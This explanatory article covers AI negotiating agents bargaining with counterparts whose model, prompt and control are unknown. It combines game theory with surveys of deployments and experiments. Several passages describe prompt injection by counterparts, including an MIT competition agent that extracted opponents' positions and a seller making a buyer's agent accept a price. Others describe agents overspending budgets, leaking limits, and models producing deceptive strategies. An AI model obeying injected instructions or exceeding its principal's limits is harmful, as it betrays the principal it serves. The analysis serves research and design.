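# AI agents negotiating with counterparts whose model, prompts and control are unknown

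## What a negotiating agent may not know about its counterpart

An AI negotiating agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that bargains on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. It asks for prices, makes and answers offers, and sometimes closes the deal. Its counterpart, the party on the other side, may be another such agent, a simpler program or a human, and the agent often cannot tell which from the conversation.

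A manufacturer's procurement agent asks a supplier it has never dealt with for a quotation on a machined part. Forty seconds later it receives a reply in fluent, friendly English, offering the part at 92 with delivery in three weeks and possibly some room on price for a larger order. The reply could have come from a salesperson, a chatbot running on any of several dozen language models, an old ordering system filling in a template, or a trainee who pastes in whatever a chatbot suggests.

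### Four separate unknowns

The procurement agent does not know its counterpart's base model or system prompt, who controls the counterpart, or the supplier's private circumstances. These should be considered separately because learning one reveals little about the others.

The base model is the language model that the counterpart runs on. Suppose two suppliers have the same costs and give their agents identical instructions, including one to hold the price at 85 unless the buyer offers something in return. One supplier pays for a leading model, and the other uses a small free one to save money. The agent on the leading model might still follow that instruction after twenty messages, while the agent on the free model might abandon it after five.

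An agent that knows its counterpart's model may still not know its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes before the conversation and normally hides from the other side. Britt, writing for the purchasing organisation Una, describes a Dutch experiment of October 2025 in which people played suppliers and a ChatGPT-based chatbot played the buyer. The chatbot won larger discounts and better payment terms with a competitive prompt than with a collaborative one. An agent's tone does not reveal its prompt either. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) mentions an agent nicknamed "Therapist 2.0", whose author told it to build rapport first and then use what it had learned by listening to claim value, so a counterpart would have seen only the rapport-building in the opening messages.

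Control means who gives an agent its instructions and can change or overrule them during the negotiation. In *a16z对话*, an October 2026 report in Chinese by 鲍, Vladimir Keil, chief executive of the procurement start-up Lio, explains that at first the agent drafts a proposal in each round and a person checks it before anything happens. Later, as trust grows, customers let the agent negotiate alone. A supplier may be unable to tell which arrangement it faces, because the model, the prompt and the sentence on its screen could be identical in both. One party can also control several apparent sellers. If three companies quote 95, 97 and 98, a single wholesaler may own them all, and their agents may well run on three different models with three different prompts. A buyer could then identify every model correctly and still wrongly believe that the companies were competing.

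As in any negotiation, an agent may also not know its counterpart's private circumstances, such as costs, deadlines and other customers. These can change the counterpart's behavior even when its prompt stays the same. Suppose a supplier's agent is prompted to look up the current lowest acceptable price in a database. On Monday the supplier's order book is full, but on Friday a customer cancels and the warehouse has to be emptied. The agent will now accept much less, although its prompt hasn't changed.

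Game theorists call all of this a player's *type*, which covers everything private about the player that affects how it will act, including its limits, patience and manner of bargaining. This simplifies the mathematics but hides the fact that the parts of an AI agent's type come from different places: the model developer, whoever wrote the prompt, whoever can intervene, and the state of the supplier's business.

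### The terms of a bargain

Suppose the part is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 70 to make and deliver. If neither has a better alternative, the buyer would pay at most 100 and the seller would accept no less than 70. These limits are their reservation prices, and the range between them is the zone of possible agreement.

Surplus is the gain from a deal compared with no deal. At a price *p*, the buyer gains 100 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 70. A price of 80 gives the buyer 20 and the seller 10, while the 92 in the supplier's first reply would give the buyer 8 and the seller 22. The total is 30 in both cases because the price only divides the surplus. In an impasse, the two sides fail to agree although a zone exists, and neither gains anything.

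Failing to agree is sometimes the right result. If the seller's cost were 105, no price would be acceptable to both sides. But a buyer who does not know the cost may get the same refusal from a seller at 105 who cannot go lower and a seller at 70 who is bluffing.

Reservation prices also depend on alternatives. Once another firm credibly offers the same part at 88, the buyer has no reason to pay this seller more than that, and the zone shrinks to between 70 and 88. The buyer with the three quotations of 95, 97 and 98, not knowing that the wholesaler controls them all, may take the 95 and think it has found the best price on the market, even though its surplus is only 5 and the wholesaler's is 25.

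A negotiation over price alone is *distributive*, because one side's gain is the other's loss. A negotiation over several issues can be *integrative*, because the right trade increases the total gain. Suppose delivery in one week is worth an extra 6 to the buyer and costs the seller an extra 2. Adding it raises the joint surplus from 30 to 34. At a price of 83, the buyer gains 23 and the seller 11, compared with 20 and 10 at a price of 80 with slow delivery. To find that trade, at least one of them has to discover what the other cares about, so ignorance of a counterpart can reduce the joint surplus as well as affect how it is divided.

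### How a language-model agent negotiates

A language model takes in text and produces more text. To run a negotiation, ordinary software calls the model in a loop. At each turn, the software assembles the system prompt, the message history (ending with the counterpart's latest message) and any information fetched from elsewhere. The model writes a continuation, and the software sends some or all of it to the counterpart. In the simplest designs, the model's only information about earlier turns is what the software includes in the new input.

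For the buyer in the example, the system prompt might describe the part, set a target of 80 and a ceiling of 95, and forbid the agent to disclose either. Britt lists target prices, walk-away thresholds, risk tolerances and compliance rules among the limits that firms give such tools. A firm can put a limit in the prompt, where the model reads it and might reveal it, or in the surrounding software, which blocks any offer above 95 whatever the model writes.

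An agent's counterpart may never see much of what the agent's model writes. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition at MIT in which 278 people wrote prompts for agents that then negotiated with one another 180,098 times. The prompt that earned the most points in the integrative scenarios made its agent reason at length before bargaining. The agent had to work out its role and goals, each item's value, an acceptable price range with a walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities, and only then choose a strategy. The prompt also told the agent to hide all of this from its counterpart, which saw polite messages and offers.

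Tools are functions the model can call, such as a stock database, a market price feed or a form that issues a purchase order. They can change how a negotiation goes. In one of Keil's examples, a supplier wants 10 percent more because oil has risen by 10 percent. Lio's system shows a human negotiator that oil-based material makes up only 30 percent of the part, so a far smaller increase is justified. An autonomous agent could use the same figure.

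The last element is the step at which an offer becomes binding. When an agent writes "we accept 80", those are words in a chat, and their effect depends on what the software and the people behind it do next. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, distinguish three degrees of autonomy:

- At the assisted stage the software drafts terms and flags risks but does not act towards outsiders. One utility company's system notices that a contract is due for early renewal, drafts the new one and may even prepare the email, and leaves the sending to a person.
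- A semi-autonomous system can accept pre-approved clauses or move a price within set limits, and people keep the critical decisions.
- A fully autonomous system negotiates from start to finish within guardrails. Walmart uses one to agree replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval.

PYMNTS lists Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies running AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms. But Revilla and Saenz, writing a year earlier, placed Maersk and Vodafone at the semi-autonomous stage, and at Maersk a human expert approved the final agreement. A contract can be binding even if the agent's acceptance alone did not make it so. A supplier may make its last possible concession to reach a price of 80, then find that the agent had no authority to accept and that a person now wants 77. Car dealers have long used a back-office manager in the same way,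 but their customers at least know that the manager exists.

### How an unknown AI differs from an unknown person

People have always bargained with strangers, and a good part of negotiating skill consists of reading them. Some of that skill carries over badly.

What an agent has learned about its counterpart may go out of date without warning. If the counterpart is also an agent, its operator can rewrite the system prompt or swap the base model between messages while the name at the top of the chat stays the same. A person who has been patient for ten messages will probably be patient in the eleventh, but that inference is weaker for an agent. A firm can also replace a human salesperson partway through a negotiation, but the buyer would usually notice.

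The counterpart may also be one of many copies. According to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, from around 2023, Pactum, which supplies Walmart's negotiating software, said its technology had helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously and saved an average of 3 percent. Unlike 2,000 human buyers, copies of one agent share their habits, apart from some randomness in how models choose words and differences in the data each copy receives. This helps the operator, who can reuse a successful method in every negotiation. Walsh similarly writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an article on the MIT competition, that agents can apply the standard advice to prepare carefully with unusual consistency across hundreds or thousands of negotiations. But the sameness is also a weakness. A supplier who finds a phrase that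 reliably draws a concession can use it again next month or pass it on to other suppliers, and a mistake that a human buying department would have made in one contract can recur in all of them.

A counterpart's messages can act as commands to an AI agent, a risk with no real human parallel. The agent's model receives both its principal's instructions and its counterpart's messages as text, and developers train models to follow instructions. A counterpart can therefore include a sentence that the model treats as an order, a technique known as prompt injection. One of the best agents at claiming value in the MIT competition used it to make opponents reveal their positions. The competition took place in February 2025, so it is poor evidence of how often the technique works on current models. Even so, an agent takes a risk just by reading a message from an unknown counterpart, whereas a human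 buyer can read one from an unknown seller, disbelieve it and be no worse off.

### Where such agents are in use

Supplier negotiation is the older use, and Walmart is the best-documented case. Procurement Magazine (2026) describes Pactum's agents negotiating payment terms and price discounts for the company. Revilla and Saenz report that Maersk used AI to negotiate freight services and that Vodafone used it for maintenance and operations contracts.

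Most of this activity concerns routine purchases. Keil says this is because large companies without agents lacked the staff to negotiate purchases below 50,000 dollars, so even an imperfect agent is better than no negotiation. Keil sells such agents and has an interest in making this argument, but it is sensible. It assumes, however, that the agent cannot leave the buyer worse off than paying the asking price, which is less obvious if a counterpart can extract the buyer's limits or slip in bad terms. For supply contracts worth hundreds of millions, Lio keeps human specialists involved throughout. Unilever is also cautious. Its AI lab built an interface to help manage more than 33 billion dollars of yearly spending on materials, according to Kervin (2026), in *AI can speed up procurement, but it doesn’t get the final say*.

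It is unclear whether any of this lowers prices much. *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 213 procurement executives by the research firm Gartner in March and April 2026. They saw less value from AI in purchasing costs and commercial outcomes than in other key areas. The survey covers AI in procurement generally, so it does not refute Pactum's 3 percent figure, but it is a reason not to generalise from a vendor's best customer.

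Consumer purchasing agents are newer and have spread faster. Meta launched its Muse agent in September 2026, only in the United States and Canada, and by late October people had downloaded it more than 10 million times, according to an estimate in *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI launched its always-on agents, Dots, in the same month, and on October 21 Anthropic previewed Claude Duet, which can make online purchases with the user's approval. On December 2 OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus subscription. Plus users in the United States also gained a Wallet feature, which completes purchases once they approve (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

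So far these agents shop more than they bargain. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent notices an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another, an agent sees a recently bought television on sale for 300 dollars less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request after the user agrees. Bargaining between two agents is further along elsewhere. Vaccaro and colleagues point to agents that negotiate legal contracts with each other, and agents have traded for real people in trial markets such as Project Deal.

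Retailers are deciding which unknown agents to deal with. Amazon blocks outside shopping agents, including Muse, while Walmart allows them. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) introduced Agent Profiles, which let a customer register each assistant separately and either approve every purchase or set a spending limit, such as 50, 100 or 200 dollars. Home Depot will admit agents that identify themselves and the customer they act for, and is discussing with Meta how Muse should do so, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026). The retailer would then know who the principal is and could use the product's name to narrow down the base model, but it would still not know what the customer had told the agent to do or how much the customer was willing to pay.

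## What bargaining theory says about a counterpart of unknown type

The machined part from the earlier example is still worth 100 to the buyer, but the seller's cost is now either 40 or 70, depending on whether the seller has bought a newer machine. The buyer considers the two costs equally likely. The buyer can make one final offer, and the seller will accept anything that covers its cost.

### Treating the stranger as a draw from a population

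With a single final offer, the buyer only has to think about the seller's cost. In a longer negotiation, it would also have to think about what the seller believes about the buyer, then about what the seller thinks the buyer believes about the seller, and so on indefinitely. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) blamed this regress for game theory's slow progress with such situations and proposed a way around it.

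Harsanyi imagines a lottery, held before the game starts, that draws each player's type from a hypothetical population. Each player sees its own type but not the other's, and both know the odds. The result is an ordinary game with a chance event at the beginning, which the usual methods can handle. In Harsanyi's example, two firms compete on price, and the lottery determines each firm's costs, its financial resources and how much it has found out about the other. So a supplier's agent that holds a file on the buyer's past orders is a different type from one that doesn't, even if their costs are the same.

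Each offer from the seller can change the probabilities the buyer assigns to the seller's type. In Bayesian updating, the buyer multiplies the probability of each type by the chance that this type would have made the offer, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the seller names an opening price before the buyer's final offer. A high-cost seller always opens at 92, and a low-cost seller opens at 92 half the time and at 80 the other half. If the seller opens at 80, the buyer knows that the cost is 40. If the seller opens at 92, the results before rescaling are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for high cost and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for low cost, so the probability of low cost falls from a half to a third.

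But the low-cost seller does better by opening at 92, because the buyer then offers 70 and the seller earns 30, whereas opening at 80 brings an offer of 40 and no profit. If the low-cost seller always opens at 92 too, the buyer can no longer infer the seller's cost from the opening price. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no type of either player would do better by switching, given what the others are doing.

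### What a detector is worth

If the buyer has no information about the seller's cost, an offer of 40 succeeds half the time and gains the buyer 60 when it does, for an average of 30. An offer of 70 always succeeds and gains 30. If the buyer knew the cost, it would offer exactly that amount and gain 60 or 30, for an average of 45, so knowing the cost is worth 15 on average.

Now suppose the buyer has a detector, a program that reads the seller's messages and labels the seller low-cost or high-cost, with 80 percent accuracy for either kind. After the label "low", an offer of 40 has an expected gain of 0.8 × 60 = 48, so the buyer offers 40. After the label "high", the same offer has an expected gain of 0.2 × 60 = 12, so the buyer offers 70 instead and gains 30. Each label comes up half the time, so the buyer gains 39 on average.

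| Buyer's policy | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always offer 40 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Always offer 70 | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Follow the 80 percent detector | 39 | 3 | 3 |
| Know the cost | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with always offering 70, using the detector leaves the buyer 9 better off and the seller 12 worse off. The net loss of 3 comes from high-cost sellers that the detector mislabels, who refuse an offer of 40 although both sides could have gained from a deal.

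This example is a favorable case for the detector, because at even odds the buyer has no other basis for choosing between the two offers. If 90 percent of sellers instead have the low cost, always offering 40 yields an average of 54. A seller labeled "high" still has a 69 percent chance of having the low cost, so offering 40 is still better than offering 70. The detector therefore never changes the buyer's decision and adds nothing to the buyer's gain. Even perfect knowledge would add only 3.

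A worse problem is that a low-cost seller who knows about the detector wants to be labelled "high", since it earns 30 from an offer of 70 and nothing from an offer of 40. If it copies a high-cost seller's messages exactly, the detector returns "high" 80 percent of the time for both types. The buyer then learns nothing about the seller's cost from the label, and its expected payoff falls back to 30. While the buyer still trusts the labels, copying raises the low-cost seller's chance of an offer of 70 from 20 to 80 percent, which is worth 18 to it. A detector therefore stays useful only if it relies on something that would cost the seller more than 18 to fake. A human sales team might find it hard to change its habits for each customer, but an operator can change an agent's style with one line in the prompt. Real detectors also tend to look for a model or a prompt, and even identifying either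 correctly would not reveal the seller's cost.

The example assumes that a seller will accept a price that just covers its cost. Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Lecture G-08*, notes for students at Tel Aviv University, prove that the maker of a single final offer should take the whole surplus, but note that most people don't play that way. In many experiments the split is around half and half or two thirds to one third, because people care about fairness and refuse offers that insult them. If the low-cost seller were a person who insisted on at least 50, the low offer would yield the buyer 25 on average, and the buyer should offer 70 instead. The price can therefore depend on whether the seller is a person or a program, even when the seller's cost is the same.

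### Guessing the other side's patience

A final offer is powerful only if no other offer can follow it. Osborne and Rubinstein show that when a negotiation has a fixed last round, whoever makes the last offer takes everything. In Rubinstein's 1982 model, which has no last round, the two sides take turns making offers until they agree, and the only pressure to agree is that both sides lose by waiting.

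The model measures patience by a discount factor, δ. A factor of 0.95 means that a gain in the next round is worth 95 percent of the same gain now. Let *x* be the share that the first proposer keeps, and *z* the share that the opponent would keep if it were the proposer. The first proposer must leave the opponent just enough to make waiting pointless, so 1 − *x* = δo*z*, where δo is the opponent's discount factor. By the same reasoning 1 − *z* = δm*x*, where δm is the first proposer's own. Solving the two equations gives

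*x* = (1 − δo) / (1 − δmδo).

Suppose both sides know the cost is 70, so they are dividing 30, and the buyer makes the first offer with a discount factor of 0.95. The buyer should offer 79.3 if the seller's discount factor is 0.90, which gives the buyer 69% of the 30, and 84.6 if the seller's is 0.95, which gives the buyer 51%.

If the buyer wrongly thinks the seller is patient, it offers 84.6 when 79.3 would have been enough, and loses 5.3 of a possible 20.7. If it wrongly thinks the seller is impatient, it offers 79.3, and the seller refuses and counters. Even if the buyer learns at once from the refusal how patient the seller is, it ends up with the equivalent of 13.9 instead of 15.4. This loss is smaller, but the buyer may not learn that much from one refusal, because an impatient seller might also refuse once to look patient.

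An AI agent's patience may have little to do with its principal's. An agent loses almost nothing by exchanging another round of messages, while the firm behind it may be about to run out of parts. The prompt can also set the patience directly. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two agents running on Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, now an old model. When each agent knew the other's limits, the seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly constant as its cost changed, as Rubinstein's formula predicts. Telling an agent that it was busy and wanted to close quickly lowered the discount factor inferred from the prices. A counterpart who could not see that instruction would have had to guess its effect.

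### Why some good deals fail whatever the procedure

When the buyer offers 40 to a seller whose cost is 70, a worthwhile deal fails because the buyer was greedy. A fixed price of 70 would have avoided this. One might hope that some procedure, or a pair of clever enough agents, could always avoid it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in a wide class of cases none can. Their theorem has these conditions:

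- The buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent of each other. Each side knows its own figure and regards the other's as a random draw from an interval, with every part of the interval possible.
- The two intervals overlap, so a deal is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- Both sides are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about their average gain in money.
- Either side can stay out if it expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider puts money in.

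Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the two sides trade exactly when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

The reason is that sellers gain by exaggerating their costs, and buyers gain by understating what the item is worth to them. A seller who exaggerates loses some deals, mostly ones with little to gain, but gets a better price in the rest. A procedure that makes honesty worthwhile would have to reward both sides for it, and the two rewards add up to more than the trade produces. If the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, an outsider would have to cover a shortfall of at least 16.7 per negotiation on average, which equals the entire average surplus.

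In that case, the best possible procedure lets the two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 25. A simple game achieves this by having both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller with a cost of 60 names 65 and a buyer with a value of 80 names about 62, so they don't trade, although they had a surplus of 20 to share. Across all pairs, only 56 percent of the worthwhile trades take place. Only about 16 percent of the possible surplus is lost, however, because the trades that fail are the ones with the least to gain.

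The theorem covers every possible set of rules because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a neutral go-between could privately ask each side for its true figure, work out what each would have done in the game, and carry out the result. Neither side would gain by lying, because it could then also have gained by acting differently in the original game, which an equilibrium rules out. It is therefore enough to show that no such go-between can succeed. The result still holds if the agents negotiate for longer or both use more capable models.

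The running example violates two of these conditions, however, because the cost takes only two values and the buyer's value lies above both. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a similar counterexample, in which the seller's cost is 1 or 4, the buyer's value is 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two privately informed parties can also trade efficiently if they are sufficiently averse to risk or if their wealth affects their choices strongly enough. This result seems more relevant to a family buying a house than to a large firm buying machined parts.

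Agents can also trade more often than the theorem allows by failing to exploit what they know. When neither agent knew the other's limits, Deng and colleagues saw deals in about 92 percent of the cases where one was worthwhile. The ceiling in related theoretical models is around 74 percent, though the comparison is loose because no existing model matched their set-up. A plausible explanation is that the agents bluffed less than a fully self-interested player would. If so, a tougher counterpart could have got better terms from them.

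### Talk that costs nothing

The seller could tell the buyer that its cost is 70. Game theorists call this cheap talk, meaning a message that has no direct effect on payoffs, binds nobody and cannot be checked. A low-cost seller has as much reason to make the claim as a high-cost one, so the buyer learns nothing from it. The same goes for "I am only authorised to go down to 85" and, unless the buyer can verify it, for a statement about which model the agent runs on.

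Cheap talk can carry some information when the two sides want nearly the same thing, as in a model Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. Suppose the seller knows better than the buyer how many units the buyer will need, with every number from 0 to 1,000 equally likely, and wants the buyer to order 50 more than it needs. The buyer can't believe an exact number, because the seller would inflate it, but it can believe a vague statement. At best, the seller's message can tell the buyer which of three ranges its need falls in: below 133, between 133 and 467, or above 467. If the seller wanted a much larger order than the buyer needed, the buyer would ignore even a vague message.

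A friendly conversation with an unknown agent may therefore provide useful information about delivery dates or order sizes but none about the lowest price the agent would accept, even though it discusses all three equally fluently.

### A counterpart that may never give way

In the models so far, the unknown has been a cost, a value or a degree of patience. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, studied uncertainty about what they call strategic posture. In their model, each side has a small probability of being an obstinate type, which always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and refuses anything less. Ordinary bargainers know that obstinate types exist and can pretend to be one.

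Suppose again that both sides know the cost is 70. An obstinate seller would insist on a price of 88, and an obstinate buyer on 82. Each side gets 18 if the other gives in and 12 if it gives in itself. An ordinary bargainer won't make a small concession, because any flexibility would reveal that it isn't obstinate, while its opponent still might be. So each either holds out or gives in completely, as in a war of attrition.

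Each side gives in at a random moment, at a rate just high enough to make waiting worthwhile for the other. The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is, by Bayes' rule, to be obstinate. In equilibrium, both sides must become certain of the other's obstinacy at the same moment, because no ordinary bargainer would keep waiting for an opponent who will never give in. A side that starts with a weaker reputation for obstinacy must catch up by giving in immediately with some probability.

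If each side has a 1 percent chance of being obstinate and both are equally impatient, neither gives in at the start. An ordinary bargainer can then expect only 12, which is what it would have got by giving in at once, and delay destroys at least 6 of the 30. If the seller's chance rises to 5 percent while the buyer's stays at 1 percent, the buyer gives in immediately with a probability of 80 percent (1 minus 1/5), and an ordinary seller's expected gain rises from 12 to 16.8. The ordinary seller is the same as before, but it gains because four more sellers in a hundred are obstinate and the buyer cannot tell which kind it faces.

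Abreu and Gul also use an earlier result by Roger Myerson about the case where only one side might be obstinate. If the two sides can exchange offers quickly, the side known to be flexible almost immediately concedes at least what an obstinate counterpart would demand, however small the chance that the counterpart is obstinate. A company whose AI agent is known to be flexible could therefore do worse against an anonymous counterpart than against an identified one with the same costs.

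One sentence in a hidden prompt, such as "Never go below 88," can make an agent an obstinate type. People are rarely completely inflexible and find it hard to stay that way, but an operator can easily make an agent so, and the buyer cannot tell this agent from one that only talks as if it had such an instruction. The bargaining model also works without a fixed order of turns, which suits an open-ended chat. In earlier models, the outcome depended critically on who made the offers and how much time passed between them (Levin 2006, *Bargaining and Reputation*).

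One reason for caution is that two truly obstinate sides with conflicting demands never agree. If 1 percent of buyers and 1 percent of sellers are obstinate, this happens in 1 in 10,000 negotiations, but if such prompts made 30 percent of each obstinate, it would happen in 9 percent. Another reason is that the result depends on obstinate types never giving way. Abreu and Gul give the example of a type that demands a certain share but would accept 80 percent of it. The other side can then test it with a lower offer, and the war of attrition may no longer describe what happens. An agent running on a weak model is such a type if it is told never to concede but tends to do so after enough messages.

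People behave somewhat as the model predicts. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) introduced obstinate types into a laboratory bargaining game, and their subjects imitated those types. The subjects also made aggressive demands more often and took longer to settle than the theory predicts. If AI agents do the same, hidden prompts that forbid concessions will waste more surplus than the equilibrium figures suggest.

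### If each side could read the other's instructions

Imitation works because the instructions are hidden. A branch of game theory studies what happens when players can see each other's instructions. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before acting.

Suppose two agents can each state their true limits or bluff. If both are honest, each earns 10. If one bluffs, it earns 14 and the honest one earns 2. If both bluff, each earns 5. This is a prisoner's dilemma: bluffing earns more whatever the other side does, so two self-interested agents bluff and earn 5 each. Now suppose each side submits a program to choose for it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a solution by the economist Preston McAfee. In this setting, his program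 would be honest if the other program is identical to it and bluff otherwise. When both sides submit it, each earns 10. If one side switches to a program that always bluffs, the other side's program bluffs too and each earns 5, so neither side gains by switching.

According to *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021), Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by binding itself irreversibly to a conditional choice. Instructions that the other side can read make such a commitment believable. A seller without a no-concession prompt can then no longer pretend to have one. A seller that has one gains at first, since a buyer who reads "never go below 88" does better to pay 88 than to walk away. But the buyer can adopt its own instructions in advance to pay 85 and to refuse to deal with any agent whose instructions fix a higher price. A seller that expects this will leave "never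 go below 88" out of its prompt.

Letting negotiating programs read each other permits better outcomes but doesn't guarantee them. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a folk theorem under which conditional programs can support any feasible division that gives each side at least what it could secure alone, so there are many equilibria. If the buyer's program will trade only with a program that accepts 82, and the seller's only with one that accepts 88, they reach no deal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* notes that most earlier research studied the equilibria and neglected the failure to settle on one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that any equilibrium of the ordinary game remains one when programs are visible, because each side can submit a program that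 ignores the other. In the example, two programs that always bluff are still in equilibrium.

McAfee's program is also fragile, since an extra space in one copy would make the two different. Other designs look for a proof that the other program will cooperate, but a prompt in plain English has no such proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* therefore uses language models to interpret the other side's program approximately. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) also had leading models write the programs, and deceptive strategies emerged alongside cooperative ones even though each side could read the other's code.

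A system prompt only partly determines an agent's behavior. An instruction to report the cost stored in a database looks honest, but it doesn't help the buyer if the seller has entered a false cost.

### Where an AI counterpart fits the theory badly

Harsanyi's types can include even a player's psychological attributes. He represents an action that is impossible for a player as one with a payoff so low that the player would never choose it. But he assumes that every type maximises its own expected payoff, given its beliefs. Types usually describe what a player wants, knows and can do, but leave out how often it makes mistakes.

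An AI agent's errors can change which offer is best for the buyer. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a single final offer to a seller whose cost is 40 or 70, a high-cost seller's agent misreads its instructions one time in ten and accepts 40. The buyer's average gain from offering 40 rises from 30 to 33, while an offer of 70 still yields 30, so the buyer should always offer 40. High-cost sellers then lose 30 on each mistaken sale and miss the other nine deals in ten. A high-cost seller with a perfectly reliable agent also loses deals, because the buyer cannot tell it from the others. A theorist can add "accepts 40 by mistake one time in ten" to the list of types, much as Abreu and Gul added obstinate ones, but has to know the error rate first.

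Manipulation is harder to fit into this framework. The lottery draws a type once, before play begins, and the type then stays fixed. In the theory of cheap talk, a message can change the receiver's beliefs but not its preferences. Prompt injection breaks both assumptions. A seller's message that makes the buyer's agent treat "accept 92" as an order changes the buyer's type mid-game. Susceptibility to such messages could be part of a type, but the seller would then choose its words partly to inform the buyer's agent and partly to reprogram it, and none of the standard results above covers that.

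It is also hard to assign odds to the counterpart's possible types. In the simplest version of Harsanyi's theory, both sides know the same odds for every type. Harsanyi extended the theory to players whose beliefs conflict, but each player still needs some probabilities to start from. A firm can get them from past prices when it has dealt with a supplier for years. But no one has data on the full range of prompts that sellers' agents use this month, and the operators could change them all next month. Deng and colleagues found that when their agents knew nothing about each other and were given no odds, the negotiation did not correspond to a well-defined game, so they had no exact prediction to compare with the prices. The buyer's own agent may also update its beliefs less accurately than Bayes' rule requires.

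A buyer negotiating with 100 independent sellers can rely on its errors about them to partly cancel out. It can't if copies of one agent negotiate for all 100, because the agents' behavior is then not independent, even if the sellers' costs are. The buyer also may not know which sellers share an agent.

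## Experiments that pair different models and different prompts

Researchers can measure how much a counterpart's model or prompt affects a negotiation by running the same negotiation many times and changing only one side's model or prompt. In self-play, a model bargains with a copy of itself, and in cross-play, it bargains with a different model. In the experiments below, nobody told the agents which model or prompt they faced.

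### Shopping agents of unequal strength

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, an early large test, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate consumer purchases. They collected the retail prices of 100 real electronic devices, vehicles and properties, and had GPT-4o estimate the wholesale prices. They gave both agents the retail price and the product's features, but gave only the seller the wholesale price and only the buyer its budget. They set the budget at five levels, from 80 percent of the wholesale price to 120 percent of the retail price. They prompted the buyer to get the lowest price it could, reject anything over budget, and not reveal the budget unless necessary. The lowest budget was below the wholesale price, so no acceptable deal existed and both agents should have walked away.

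Nine models, all now old, played both buyer and seller against one another and against themselves on 50 of the products. The discount depended far more on the seller's model than on the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyer models, but with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, it varied by 14.9 points between seller models.

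Zhu and colleagues measured how much money weaker models lose in negotiations, using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models as the weak ones. They compared 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. Weak buyers paid 1 to 2 percent more than DeepSeek-R1 did when buying from a copy of itself. Weak sellers received 7 to 14 percent less than DeepSeek-R1 did.

These percentages are discounts on the price, so the sellers gave up a larger share of their profit. DeepSeek-R1 gave a copy of itself an average discount of 6 percent, while GPT-3.5 gave DeepSeek-R1 17 percent. For a part with a list price of 100 and a cost of 70, those discounts would leave profits of 24 and 13. The average payment was about 1.4 million dollars, so the properties affect the comparison far more than the phones do.

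Some agents broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller of the two Qwen models, went over budget in 11.8 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend 500 dollars on an iPhone that normally cost about 1,000, but whose agent paid 900. Sellers made similar mistakes. At the lowest budget, Qwen2.5-7B sold below the wholesale price in nearly 18.5 percent of cases. A buyer that recognised this model would have good reason to offer less than wholesale, which would waste time against most of the others.

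Sellers also often asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and many buyer agents told them. The seller then aimed for that figure, even when it was above the retail price, and the buyer accepted. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than the retail price when their budget was 120 percent of it.

Buyers with larger budgets also got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. This is partly because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. But buyers with plenty of money also tended to accept the first price that fell within their budget.

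### Business-school cases and a ranking of models

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and harder negotiations adapted from MBA courses. In one, a homeowner and a contractor haggle over a single price. In another, a recruiter and a candidate settle salary, bonus, start date, location and job assignment. In a third, an inventor licenses an invention to a firm that doubts regulators will approve it, so both sides can gain by making more of the payment depend on approval. The two sides have six rounds, and each sees only its own payoffs and its own alternative to a deal.

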